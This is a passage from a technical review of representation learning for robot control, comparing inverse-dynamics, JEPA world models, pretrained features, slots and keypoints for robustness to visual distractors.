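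The proof behind AC-State needed a correction. Lamb and colleagues treated a maximum k of D as enough, where D is the number of steps between the two positions furthest apart. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) construct cases where it isn't enough and show that the safe bound is 2D² + D. In the imaginary grid D is 4, so the guarantee requires looking up to 36 steps ahead, although two steps are enough to separate the cells of the middle row.

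No horizon is long enough if the motion is periodic. If the arm had to change cells at every step of an open grid, it would alternate between two sets of cells, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. From a given starting cell, it could never reach both a black and a white cell in the same number of steps, so predicting the first action might never require telling the two apart. Levine and colleagues restore the guarantee by also training the encoder to predict its own next code. The real arm's motion wasn't periodic, because the arm stayed in place when it ran into a wall.

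Even the corrected theory assumes a finite number of positions and deterministic moves. That excludes Reacher, whose joint angles and torques are continuous. In *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models*, Hutter and Hansen (2022) study whether a one-step inverse model determines the multi-step one or the full dynamics in general decision problems. They conclude that it sometimes does, but that the answer is complicated.

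### World models that predict representations

Recent work on continuous control has returned to one-step prediction and combined it with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model that predicts the next representation without reconstructing the image. When a JEPA's encoder is trained only on predicting the next representation, it tends to collapse, giving every image the same vector.

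*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeWM, a 15-million-parameter model that turns each image into 192 numbers. It prevents collapse with a term called SIGReg, which projects a batch of these representations onto about a thousand random directions and penalises any projection that doesn't look like a standard normal distribution. SIGReg requires the representation to vary but doesn't specify what it should vary with, so a representation that tracks a passing car would satisfy it as well as one that tracks the arm.

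Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, replace SIGReg with inverse dynamics. Their model, SMWM, reduces

‖g(z, a) − z′‖² + λ · ‖ψ(z, z′) − a‖²,

where z and z′ are successive representations, g predicts the next one and ψ predicts the action. If z were constant, ψ could do no better than guess the average action, and its error would equal the variance of the actions. Any lower error requires a representation that carries information.

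In one test, the image showed two dots. The action moved one of them, and the other jumped about at random. After training, two directions of the 64-dimensional representation held almost all the variance, and they matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot. Both terms of the loss help remove the random dot, because encoding it doesn't help ψ and its jumps increase the error of g. A distractor that moves smoothly adds much less to the error of g, so the loss penalizes SMWM less for encoding it.

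### A latent state in two parts

Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, keep both SIGReg and inverse dynamics, and divide the 192 numbers into a controllable part c with 128 and an uncontrollable part u with 64. Their objective is

‖g(c, a) − c′‖² + ‖h(u) − u′‖² + α · ‖ψ(c, c′) − a‖² + β · ‖χ(u, u′) − a‖² + γ · SIGReg.

The first two terms are the losses for predicting how c and u change, and only the prediction for c uses the action. The third is the inverse dynamics loss, which requires c to carry information about the action. The fourth is an adversarial loss, in which a small network χ is trained to predict the action from u. The gradient changes sign between χ and the encoder, so the encoder learns to make χ's predictions worse, which removes information about the arm from u. SIGReg then requires u to vary with something else, and a moving background is an obvious candidate. On Reacher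 the weights α, β and γ are 10, 1 and 0.09.

No term directly prevents c from also storing the background. SIGReg discourages this because its target distribution has independent coordinates, and storing the same information in both parts would make them correlated.

CF-JEPA chooses actions by search instead of training a policy. It encodes a picture of the desired outcome, draws 300 candidate action sequences and uses g to predict where each one leads. It scores each candidate by summing ‖c − c_goal‖ over the predicted steps, then draws new candidates near the best ones. After 30 rounds, the robot executes the best plan and the search starts again from a new image.

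The model learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. For Reacher, a SAC policy produced the recordings, which consist of 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each. The results are therefore evidence about representations, but they don't show how well an actor and a critic would learn from c using rewards.

### Two rectangles at the edge of the picture

Byrd and colleagues add coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image at constant speed. Each extends 49 pixels into the 224-pixel image, not far enough to cover the task. All three models trained with the rectangles present, so these are seen distractors.

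Reacher here uses the Control Suite arm with different rules. An attempt succeeds if, within 50 steps, the joints match those in a goal image taken from 25 steps later in the same recording. The other tasks are pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T), moving a cube with a gripper (OGBench Cube) and moving a dot through a door (TwoRoom). The table gives success rates on clean images and on images with two rectangles.

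| Task | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 → 0.07 | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.61 → 0.48 |
| Push-T | 0.96 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.87 |
| OGBench Cube | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | 0.87 → 0.33 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 0.95 → 0.95 |

On Reacher with rectangles, CF-JEPA leads SMWM by 0.38, about five standard errors over three training runs. On the other three tasks, the two are equally robust until the image contains many rectangles. With 64 rectangles on Push-T, SMWM falls to 0.27 and CF-JEPA to 0.57. With 32 on TwoRoom, SMWM scores 0.46 and CF-JEPA 0.82. SMWM's results vary widely between runs in these conditions, which Byrd and colleagues attribute to collapse in only some runs.

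Ivashkov and colleagues suggest that Reacher is harder because the arm is thin and fills little of the image. Its actions may matter too. In the dot test, the action was exactly the dot's displacement between two images. In their Reacher setup, the two images are five steps apart, so ψ has to recover five torques for each joint from a single change in that joint's angle. It also doesn't receive the arm's initial velocity, because each representation comes from one still frame. Much of the action therefore can't be predicted from any encoder's output, and the inverse loss protects only weakly against collapse. Consistent with this, Ivashkov and colleagues found that SMWM's planning performance on clean Reacher dropped to near-random when they lowered λ from 5 to 0.1, the value that worked best on TwoRoom.

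This also casts some doubt on the comparison. SMWM's weight for Reacher was still the 5 that its inventors had chosen on clean images, and a higher one might have prevented the collapse. The results don't isolate the benefit of dividing the representation either, because LeWM has SIGReg, SMWM has inverse dynamics, and CF-JEPA has both. A model with both terms and an undivided representation would show whether the split is necessary, but Byrd and colleagues don't report one.

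### Measuring collapse

To measure collapse, Byrd and colleagues take the representations of 256 images and compute the variance λᵢ along each principal direction. The participation ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

If four directions have variance 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. If one direction has variance 10 and three have 0.1, it is 10.3² / 100.03 ≈ 1.06. The ratio is roughly the number of directions that vary appreciably, and its minimum is 1.

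| Model on Reacher | Clean | Two rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 48.2 | 2.24 |
| SMWM | 3.71 | 1.0 |
| CF-JEPA | 42.3 | 12.9 |

A low ratio can be enough to represent the arm's pose. Each of Reacher's two joint angles runs round a circle, which takes two coordinates, so the pose needs only four directions. SMWM's ratio of 3.71 on clean images is close to four. With rectangles, its ratio is 1, and a single direction is far too little to make two independent angles easy to read.

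A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean success either, since the variation could come from the rectangles. Byrd and colleagues therefore trained decoders to reconstruct the image from each frozen representation. The decoders produced a clear arm from CF-JEPA's c but only a blurred one from its u. They couldn't recover the arm at all from LeWM or SMWM.

LeWM's fall from 48.2 to 2.24 is puzzling, because SIGReg should penalise such a flat distribution heavily. Byrd and colleagues say nothing in LeWM's objective prevents collapse under irrelevant signals, but that doesn't explain why training settled so far from SIGReg's target.

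In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove that, for linear systems, next-step prediction with an anti-collapse term can reach its minimum while losing the controllable unstable modes. These are directions in which small deviations grow unless the controller corrects them, like the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. No controller can stabilise the system from a representation that lacks them. Adding an inverse dynamics loss encourages the encoder to keep these directions, and experiments with images of a cart and pole, a walking robot and a maze supported this.

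### The price on clean images

CF-JEPA is more robust but scores lower than LeWM on clean Reacher, by anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. The reported gap is 0.25, but Byrd and colleagues copied the clean scores of LeWM and SMWM from the papers that introduced them, and those papers used different settings. When Ivashkov and colleagues trained their own model with SIGReg in place of inverse dynamics, it did about as well as SMWM on Reacher, so it must have scored near 0.66, not the 0.86 listed for LeWM. On OGBench Cube it reached 0.59, compared with the 0.74 listed for LeWM.

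Byrd and colleagues suspect that the inverse dynamics loss causes the deficit, because the representation has to encode the agent's dynamics as well as predict future states. Ivashkov and colleagues' side-by-side comparison gives this explanation little support on Reacher.

The cause seems to be different on Push-T, where CF-JEPA does better with rectangles (0.87) than without (0.78). The clean Push-T image contains nothing uncontrollable, yet SIGReg still requires u to vary. Byrd and colleagues think that useful information about the block ends up in u, where the planner doesn't use it. Consistent with this, the block's position and angle were easier to read from c after training with rectangles. The model trained with rectangles also scored 0.87 on clean images, so adding artificial distractors during training may prevent part of the performance loss, at least on tasks with an empty background.

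### Tasks that require seeing the arm

On OGBench Cube, SMWM still scored 0.73 with 128 rectangles filling the outer part of the image. Success didn't change even when Byrd and colleagues covered the scene completely or turned the camera away from the robot. In this task, an action specifies where the gripper should go, and a built-in solver computes the joint movements. The planner needs a usable encoding of the goal image but not of the current one, so success is weak evidence that a model can perceive the arm among distractors.

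Byrd and colleagues therefore added a task from the ManiSkill simulator in which an arm carries a cube it already holds to a goal position. The actions set joint positions, so the model has to infer the arm's pose from the image. With 16 rectangles, success depended on how close to the goal the cube had to get:

| Required distance | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
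| 5 cm | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 4 cm | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 3 cm | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 2 cm | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

CF-JEPA leads at every distance, and its lead over SMWM tends to grow as the required precision increases. But with only three runs per model, none of its leads over SMWM reaches two standard errors. The six rows also aren't independent, because they are results for the same task at different thresholds. Without scores on clean images, we also can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the rectangles.

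### A target that no action can move

The main objection to filtering by action is that it can discard things the robot doesn't control, such as the target disc in Reacher. Sun, Zang and colleagues raise this objection against Denoised MDPs. Like the street scene, the disc's position cancels out of the action prediction, and a policy can't know where to reach if its representation omits that position.

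Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, prove that this problem exists and that requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't solve it. In Reacher, for example, the reward is 0 as long as the tip is outside the target, whether the disc lies to the left or to the right, so an encoder can merge the two situations and still predict the reward perfectly. VIBES avoids this because it also has to predict later latents.

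Rakelly and colleagues also tested this in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 random steps, froze them and then trained SAC on the representations. With the inverse dynamics encoder, SAC learned more slowly and reached a lower score, and a decoder couldn't locate the fruit accurately. The gap widened when ten coloured circles appeared at random in the background. An encoder trained to predict its own next representation kept the information about the fruit and worked well. They prove that a representation trained this way is sufficient for any reward, but it preserves everything predictable, including details irrelevant to the task.

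A goal image avoids the problem because it expresses the target in terms of the arm. CF-JEPA's planner compares the current arm with the arm in the picture, and success means that the joints match, so the encoder can drop a target disc without losing anything the planner needs. But someone has to supply a picture of the arm already at the target, which may be hard to get if the arm has never reached it. If the only information about the target is a disc in the camera image and a reward for touching it, the planner has no such picture.

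The disc might survive in CF-JEPA's uncontrollable part, u. A policy trained by reward on both c and u could then use it, but would also have to learn to ignore the rectangles stored beside it. Byrd and colleagues don't try training such a policy.

Objects that the robot can move only by touching them are an intermediate case. On Push-T, the pusher's movement reveals most of the action, whether or not it touches the block. A linear readout from SMWM's representation explained 66% of the variance in the block's orientation, compared with 93% for the SIGReg model's. Readouts from both representations located the pusher almost perfectly. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that SMWM can lose information unrelated to the training actions, but they consider this desirable.

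### Distractors that react

The filter also fails in the opposite direction, by keeping distractors. If a bystander steps back when the arm swings, p(ξ′ | ξ, a) no longer cancels, and the person's movement helps predict what the arm did. Inverse dynamics therefore gives the encoder a reason to represent the person. In CF-JEPA, the adversarial loss would also push information about the person out of u, leaving only c to encode it. Byrd and colleagues say the model would need to be extended to handle a person working next to the robot. Tracking the person may well be desirable for safety, but it brings back the clutter that the split was meant to remove.

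A distractor can cause this problem even if the arm has no effect on it. If an operator stops the arm whenever a lamp turns red, the lamp predicts the action even though no action affects the lamp. The policy in the formula then becomes π(a | s, ξ), which doesn't cancel either. Lamb and colleagues avoided this on their robot by choosing actions at random. Byrd and colleagues avoided it by drawing the rectangles onto existing recordings, so the recorded actions can't have depended on them. If people gave demonstrations in a busy workshop and reacted to what was going on around them, their actions would depend on the distractors.

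## Pretrained features, object slots and keypoints

An encoder trained only on a robot's own experience can't learn to ignore something that never varied, such as the colour of the table. Networks trained on large collections of other images may already have learned to ignore such features. Some researchers freeze such a network and use its output as the representation. Others use one to divide the image into objects or to track a few chosen points.

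### Surface normals instead of colours

In *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations*, Chen, Sax and colleagues (2020) trained policies with reinforcement learning to control a simulated Franka arm. In Reach, the gripper has to move to a random place marked by a sphere. In Pick + Place, it has to carry a cube to a place marked the same way. The reward is 0 near the goal and −1 everywhere else.

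The policy's input comes from a frozen network trained on a standard vision task, such as segmentation, which divides the image into objects, or estimating surface normals, the directions in which visible surfaces face. Repainting a table doesn't change its surface normals, so a perfect normals network would give the same output for every colour.

Chen and colleagues compare this with domain randomisation, in which the simulator gives the surroundings random textures during training. The tests use flat colours, never seen in training, for the table, floor and background. The results table shows success rates in training and in these tests.

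| Policy input | Random textures in training | Reach | Pick + Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | no | 100% → 4% | 0% → 0% |
| Segmentation features | no | 100% → 88% | 100% → 92% |
| Surface normal features | no | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Raw pixels | yes | 70% → 20% | 0% → 0% |
| Segmentation features | yes | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% |
| Surface normal features | yes | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

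Training with random textures slightly improved the pixel-based agent's results in the Reach tests but made the task harder to learn. The vision features avoided this trade-off because their networks had learned to handle changes in appearance before reinforcement learning began.

Those networks had also trained on images from the same simulator, which probably accounts for some of their success. A second experiment used vision networks without that training. Policies trained with reinforcement learning in one simulated building steered a TurtleBot through two real buildings. The robot completed about 70% of its runs with features from the vision networks and 40% with policies trained from raw pixels, which did not do significantly better than policies with no visual input.

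Neither experiment added a moving distractor. Surface normals also omit colour, which is a problem if only colour identifies the target.

### Photograph features on a hand and on Reacher

In *RRL*, Shah and Kumar (2021) used a more general encoder, a ResNet-34 trained to sort 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 categories. They removed its last layer and froze the rest, then fed the resulting 512 numbers and a simulated hand's joint readings to a policy that controlled the hand. The policy first copied 25 human demonstrations and then improved by reward. It learned to hammer a nail, open a door, turn a pen and move an object, often almost as well as a policy given the true state.

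Shah and Kumar then tested their policies, without further training, under changed lighting, with recoloured objects or with a new object in the scene. Their policies' performance fell less than that of FERM, a method that also combines demonstrations with reward but trains its encoder on the task, with random crops. FERM was already unstable on clean images and uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

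The same features did badly on simple tasks. On clean images of the Control Suite's easy Reacher task, SAC with the frozen ResNet scored 382 after 500,000 steps, while RAD scored 955. On the walking task, the scores were 148 and 918. Shah and Kumar point to the gap between the suite's plain graphics and real photographs. Another possible reason is that the 512 numbers summarise the whole picture, which works better for recognising an arm than for measuring its joint angles.

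Training the encoder on a similar-looking task didn't solve the problem. When frozen, an encoder trained with RAD on the pole task scored 875 on that task but only 53 on Reacher.

### Pretraining against plain imitation

Most later studies of pretrained features train the policy by imitation. The policy then has a correct action to copy for every training image, so its score is decent evidence of what the representation contains. The score is much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where an actor and a critic have to discover good actions from the same representation.

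*DMC-VB* compares several ways of pretraining an encoder on a million recorded steps per task. After pretraining, the encoder stays frozen while a policy learns by behavioural cloning, which means copying the recorded actions. In plain cloning, the encoder and policy learn to copy the actions together. The distractors are videos of falling objects, a moving camera and changing robot colours, with new examples of each in the tests. These are the returns with expert demonstrations, without and with the moving distractors:

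| Encoder | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 948 → 913 | 861 → 329 |
| Inverse dynamics | 947 → 883 | 824 → 250 |
| Autoencoder | 932 → 294 | 543 → 228 |
| DINO, pretrained on photographs | 594 → 33 | 254 → 120 |
| Self-prediction | 59 → 33 | 155 → 13 |

No pretraining method beat plain behavior cloning here. Cloning and inverse dynamics lost little performance to distractors on the walking task. The same was true on the running task when the demonstrations came from a half-trained policy, where cloning fell from 460 to 417 and inverse dynamics from 458 to 420. But distractors hurt both methods on the running task with expert demonstrations, and plain cloning fell from 587 to 82 on the humanoid walking task.

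On the walking task, the autoencoder's policy was nearly perfect until the distractors appeared, which is good evidence against reconstruction. Tests with separate decoders support this. With distractors present, the decoders reconstructed the image most accurately from the autoencoder's representation, but they recovered the robot's state most accurately from the encoders trained by cloning or inverse dynamics.

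DINO's scores are harder to interpret. The network expects images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the researchers padded their 64 by 64 images to that size, and the original picture filled only 8% of the input. The padding may explain the poor clean scores but not the further drop from 594 to 33, so the distractors evidently did harm too.

Self-prediction failed even on clean images, although it had helped in Luo and colleagues' experiments. They also trained the encoder on the critic's error, whereas here self-prediction was its only training signal.

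*DMC-VB* also includes one learner that uses rewards, TD3-BC, which adds a critic to behavior cloning and learns only from the recorded data. It scored 881 on the walking task with moving distractors, slightly below cloning alone. The researchers had to train its encoder on the actor's loss to get good results, which fits the evidence that a critic's shifting targets are a poor training signal for an encoder.

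When only 20 expert recordings were available, policies did better if their encoder was first pretrained on a large set of mediocre recordings, especially with distractors. Behavior cloning and inverse dynamics worked about equally well as pretraining objectives.

### Slots that compete for the picture

A frozen network such as DINOv2 turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. Slot attention combines these into a few vectors called slots, each meant to describe one object.

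The slots start as random vectors. A learned layer computes a query q from each slot and a key κ from each patch, and the match between slot k and patch i is their dot product. Each patch then divides its attention among the slots:

A_ik = exp(q_k · κ_i / √D) / Σ_j exp(q_j · κ_i / √D),

where D is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all slots. The shares of one patch add up to 1, so a slot can only gain a patch at the expense of the others. Suppose two slots match a gripper patch with scores of 2 and 0. Their shares are then 0.88 and 0.12.

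Each slot then becomes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares. The first slot now resembles the gripper more closely, so it gets a larger share of the gripper's other patches in the next round. After a few rounds, the slots usually represent different parts of the scene. The model is trained to reconstruct the patch features from the slots with a decoder, which requires no object labels.

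*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, January 2026) compared slots with two more common kinds of features, global features, which describe the whole image with one vector, and dense features, which keep a vector for every patch. All the policies learned by imitation, using features from frozen encoders. The table shows success rates on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, under changes absent from training.

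| Encoder | Features | Distractors | Textures | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | global | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VC-1 | global | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | dense | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| DINOv2 | dense | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Theia | dense | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Slots trained on photographs | 10 slots | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Slots trained on robot videos | 10 slots | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

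The fairest comparison is between DINOv2 and the slots trained on photographs, because those slots are built on DINOv2's features. Adding the slots improved robustness to changes in texture and lighting but nearly halved success with distractors. In MetaWorld, Theia, a dense encoder that combines knowledge from several vision models, did best with distractors. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which lists clutter among the changes that slots handle drastically better than standard features.

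The results on a real Franka arm favour slots more clearly. With distractors, the two slot encoders succeeded in 37% and 27% of trials, and no other encoder exceeded 15%. Each figure comes from about 48 trials, so the better slot encoder's lead over the non-slot encoders is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Too few slots or too many

Slots fail when a cluttered scene has more objects than slots. A new object then has to share a slot, and if it shares with the gripper or the target, the policy receives a mixture of the two. Chapin and colleagues saw this in their attention maps and call it slot merging.

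They tested the explanation by changing the number of slots in the encoder trained on robot videos and training a new policy each time. Success with distractors rose from 0.34 with 4 slots to 0.46 with 10 and 0.60 with 20, which fits the explanation, because extra slots can hold the distractors separately. However, success on clean scenes fell from 0.76 with 10 slots to about 0.61 with 20, probably because some slots split useful objects into pieces.

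### Choosing which points to track

A keypoint is a position in the image that a tracking program follows from frame to frame. If the policy receives only the coordinates of a few keypoints, a change in the background can affect it only by causing tracking errors. Someone still has to choose the keypoints, and the right ones depend on the task.

Zhang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *ATK*, let the demonstrations decide. Their method scatters candidate points over one image, finds the same points in all the recordings and tracks them. It then trains a policy together with a mask m that keeps or drops each candidate. With k as the candidates' coordinates and a as the expert's action, training reduces

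−log π(a | m ⊙ k) + α · Σᵢ mᵢ,

where m ⊙ k sets the coordinates of dropped points to zero. Every point kept costs α. A point on the wall doesn't improve the prediction of the action, so dropping it lowers the loss. The same goes for a point that the tracker keeps losing. MaDi's mask, by contrast, works on pixels and learns from the critic's error.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real robots, with 20 trials per condition. Some policies copied an expert from a simulator and others copied people. The next table shows how often the policies that copied people succeeded in a toy kitchen, first with objects in new positions, then with a changed background and distractor objects as well. The image policy uses R3M's features, and the policy in the middle column uses points that GPT-4 chose from a picture and a description of the task.

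| Task | Image features | GPT-4's points | ATK's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a towel | 0.40 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| Folding a towel | 0.60 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Grapes into the oven | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Filling a pan | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.60 → 0.40 |

Randomly chosen points never worked, and using all the candidate points succeeded in at most 10% of trials. Which points are chosen therefore matters at least as much as whether points are used at all.

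Adding coloured lighting to the other changes lowered ATK's success further, to 0.25 on the pan task. Flashing lights and occlusion can make the tracker lose its points. Moving the camera also shifts every coordinate, and correcting for that requires knowing where the camera was before and after the move.

### Nineteen points and nothing else

*AFFORD2ACT* (Singh, Torshizi and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses points with a pretrained affordance model. Given a prompt such as "pour", the model marks the region of the first image where that action applies, such as a mug's handle. The system picks up to 15 points there, matches them to the same parts of other objects using DINO features, and adds 4 points on the gripper. The policy receives only these 19 points, or 38 numbers, and learns by imitation from 40 demonstrations per task. It also learns a weight for each point, which can change during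 the movement.

Across six tasks on a real robot arm, the policies succeeded in 92% of trials with familiar objects. Success was 84% with new objects of the same kind, 82% with new kinds of object, 84% with new backgrounds or lighting, and 78% with distractors, which included a person moving through the workspace. Giving every point the same weight lowered success from 92% to 52%, and success fell most in cluttered scenes.

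The policy has no image to fall back on if its points are wrong. In one trial with the prompt "pick up and stir", the affordance model marked the wrong region and the gripper crashed into the spatula. Singh and colleagues say such errors were the main cause of failure. The tracker can also drift onto something else when the gripper or a passer-by covers a point. Giving a bad point less weight can reduce its influence, but it can't recover the position of the part the point was supposed to follow.

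### A distractor in the target's place

Two studies from September 2026 show that an imitation policy can do badly when a distractor competes directly with the target. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests six robot foundation models, which are large pretrained models that act on images and instructions. All six had learned the benchmark's tasks from demonstrations and succeeded in 92% to 99% of normal trials.

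Distractors that only resembled the target did limited harm. π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to 88% with a distractor of the same category, 93% with one of the same colour and 92% with one of the same shape. But when another object stood in the target's usual position, it fell to 22%, the best result of the six models. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97% to 4% in the same condition. On a real arm, with ten trials per task, π0.5 fell from 100% to 10% on one task and to 0% on another.

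The models seem to have memorised where the target belongs. In many failed trials the gripper touched only the distractor, and π0.5 still had a 93% success rate when the target was hidden from the cameras. But putting a distractor in the target's place also means moving the target, and the move alone may cause some of the drop in success. Trials with the target moved and its old place left empty would measure this effect.

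Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, found that lookalikes can reduce success far more. They trained ACT, an imitation method, on 100 clean demonstrations of moving an object into a container. With the object and container in random positions, it succeeded in 99.7% of clean trials. Adding three objects of the target's colour reduced correct picks to 39.2%, although the robot nearly always completed the task after a correct pick. Adding two containers of the right shape barely affected picking but reduced correct placement to 33.9%. With a mixture of competing objects and containers, overall success was 14.0%.

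The two studies probably disagree about lookalikes because their training scenes differed. If the target is always in roughly the same place, a policy can find it by position and ignore a lookalike elsewhere. Chavan and colleagues randomised the positions, so their policy had to rely on appearance and could confuse the target with a similar object. A policy trained by reward could also learn to rely on position or appearance in these ways, but neither study tests one.

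Chavan and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by pasting artificial competitors into the training images, which raised success with the full mixture from 14.0% to 64.0%. A modified ACT reached 88.5%. It also trains part of the policy's attention on the object or container that matters at each moment, and receives a cropped picture of it. Standard ACT doesn't receive that picture, so the comparison isn't quite fair. On a real arm, standard ACT failed all 20 trials with the full mixture, and the modified version succeeded in 12.

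The policy trained only with pasted competitors was less sensitive to distractors than the modified version, judging by how far they shifted its internal state during placement. But after a correct pick, it chose the correct container only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for the modified version. Its internal state also distinguished less clearly between a container on the left and one on the right.
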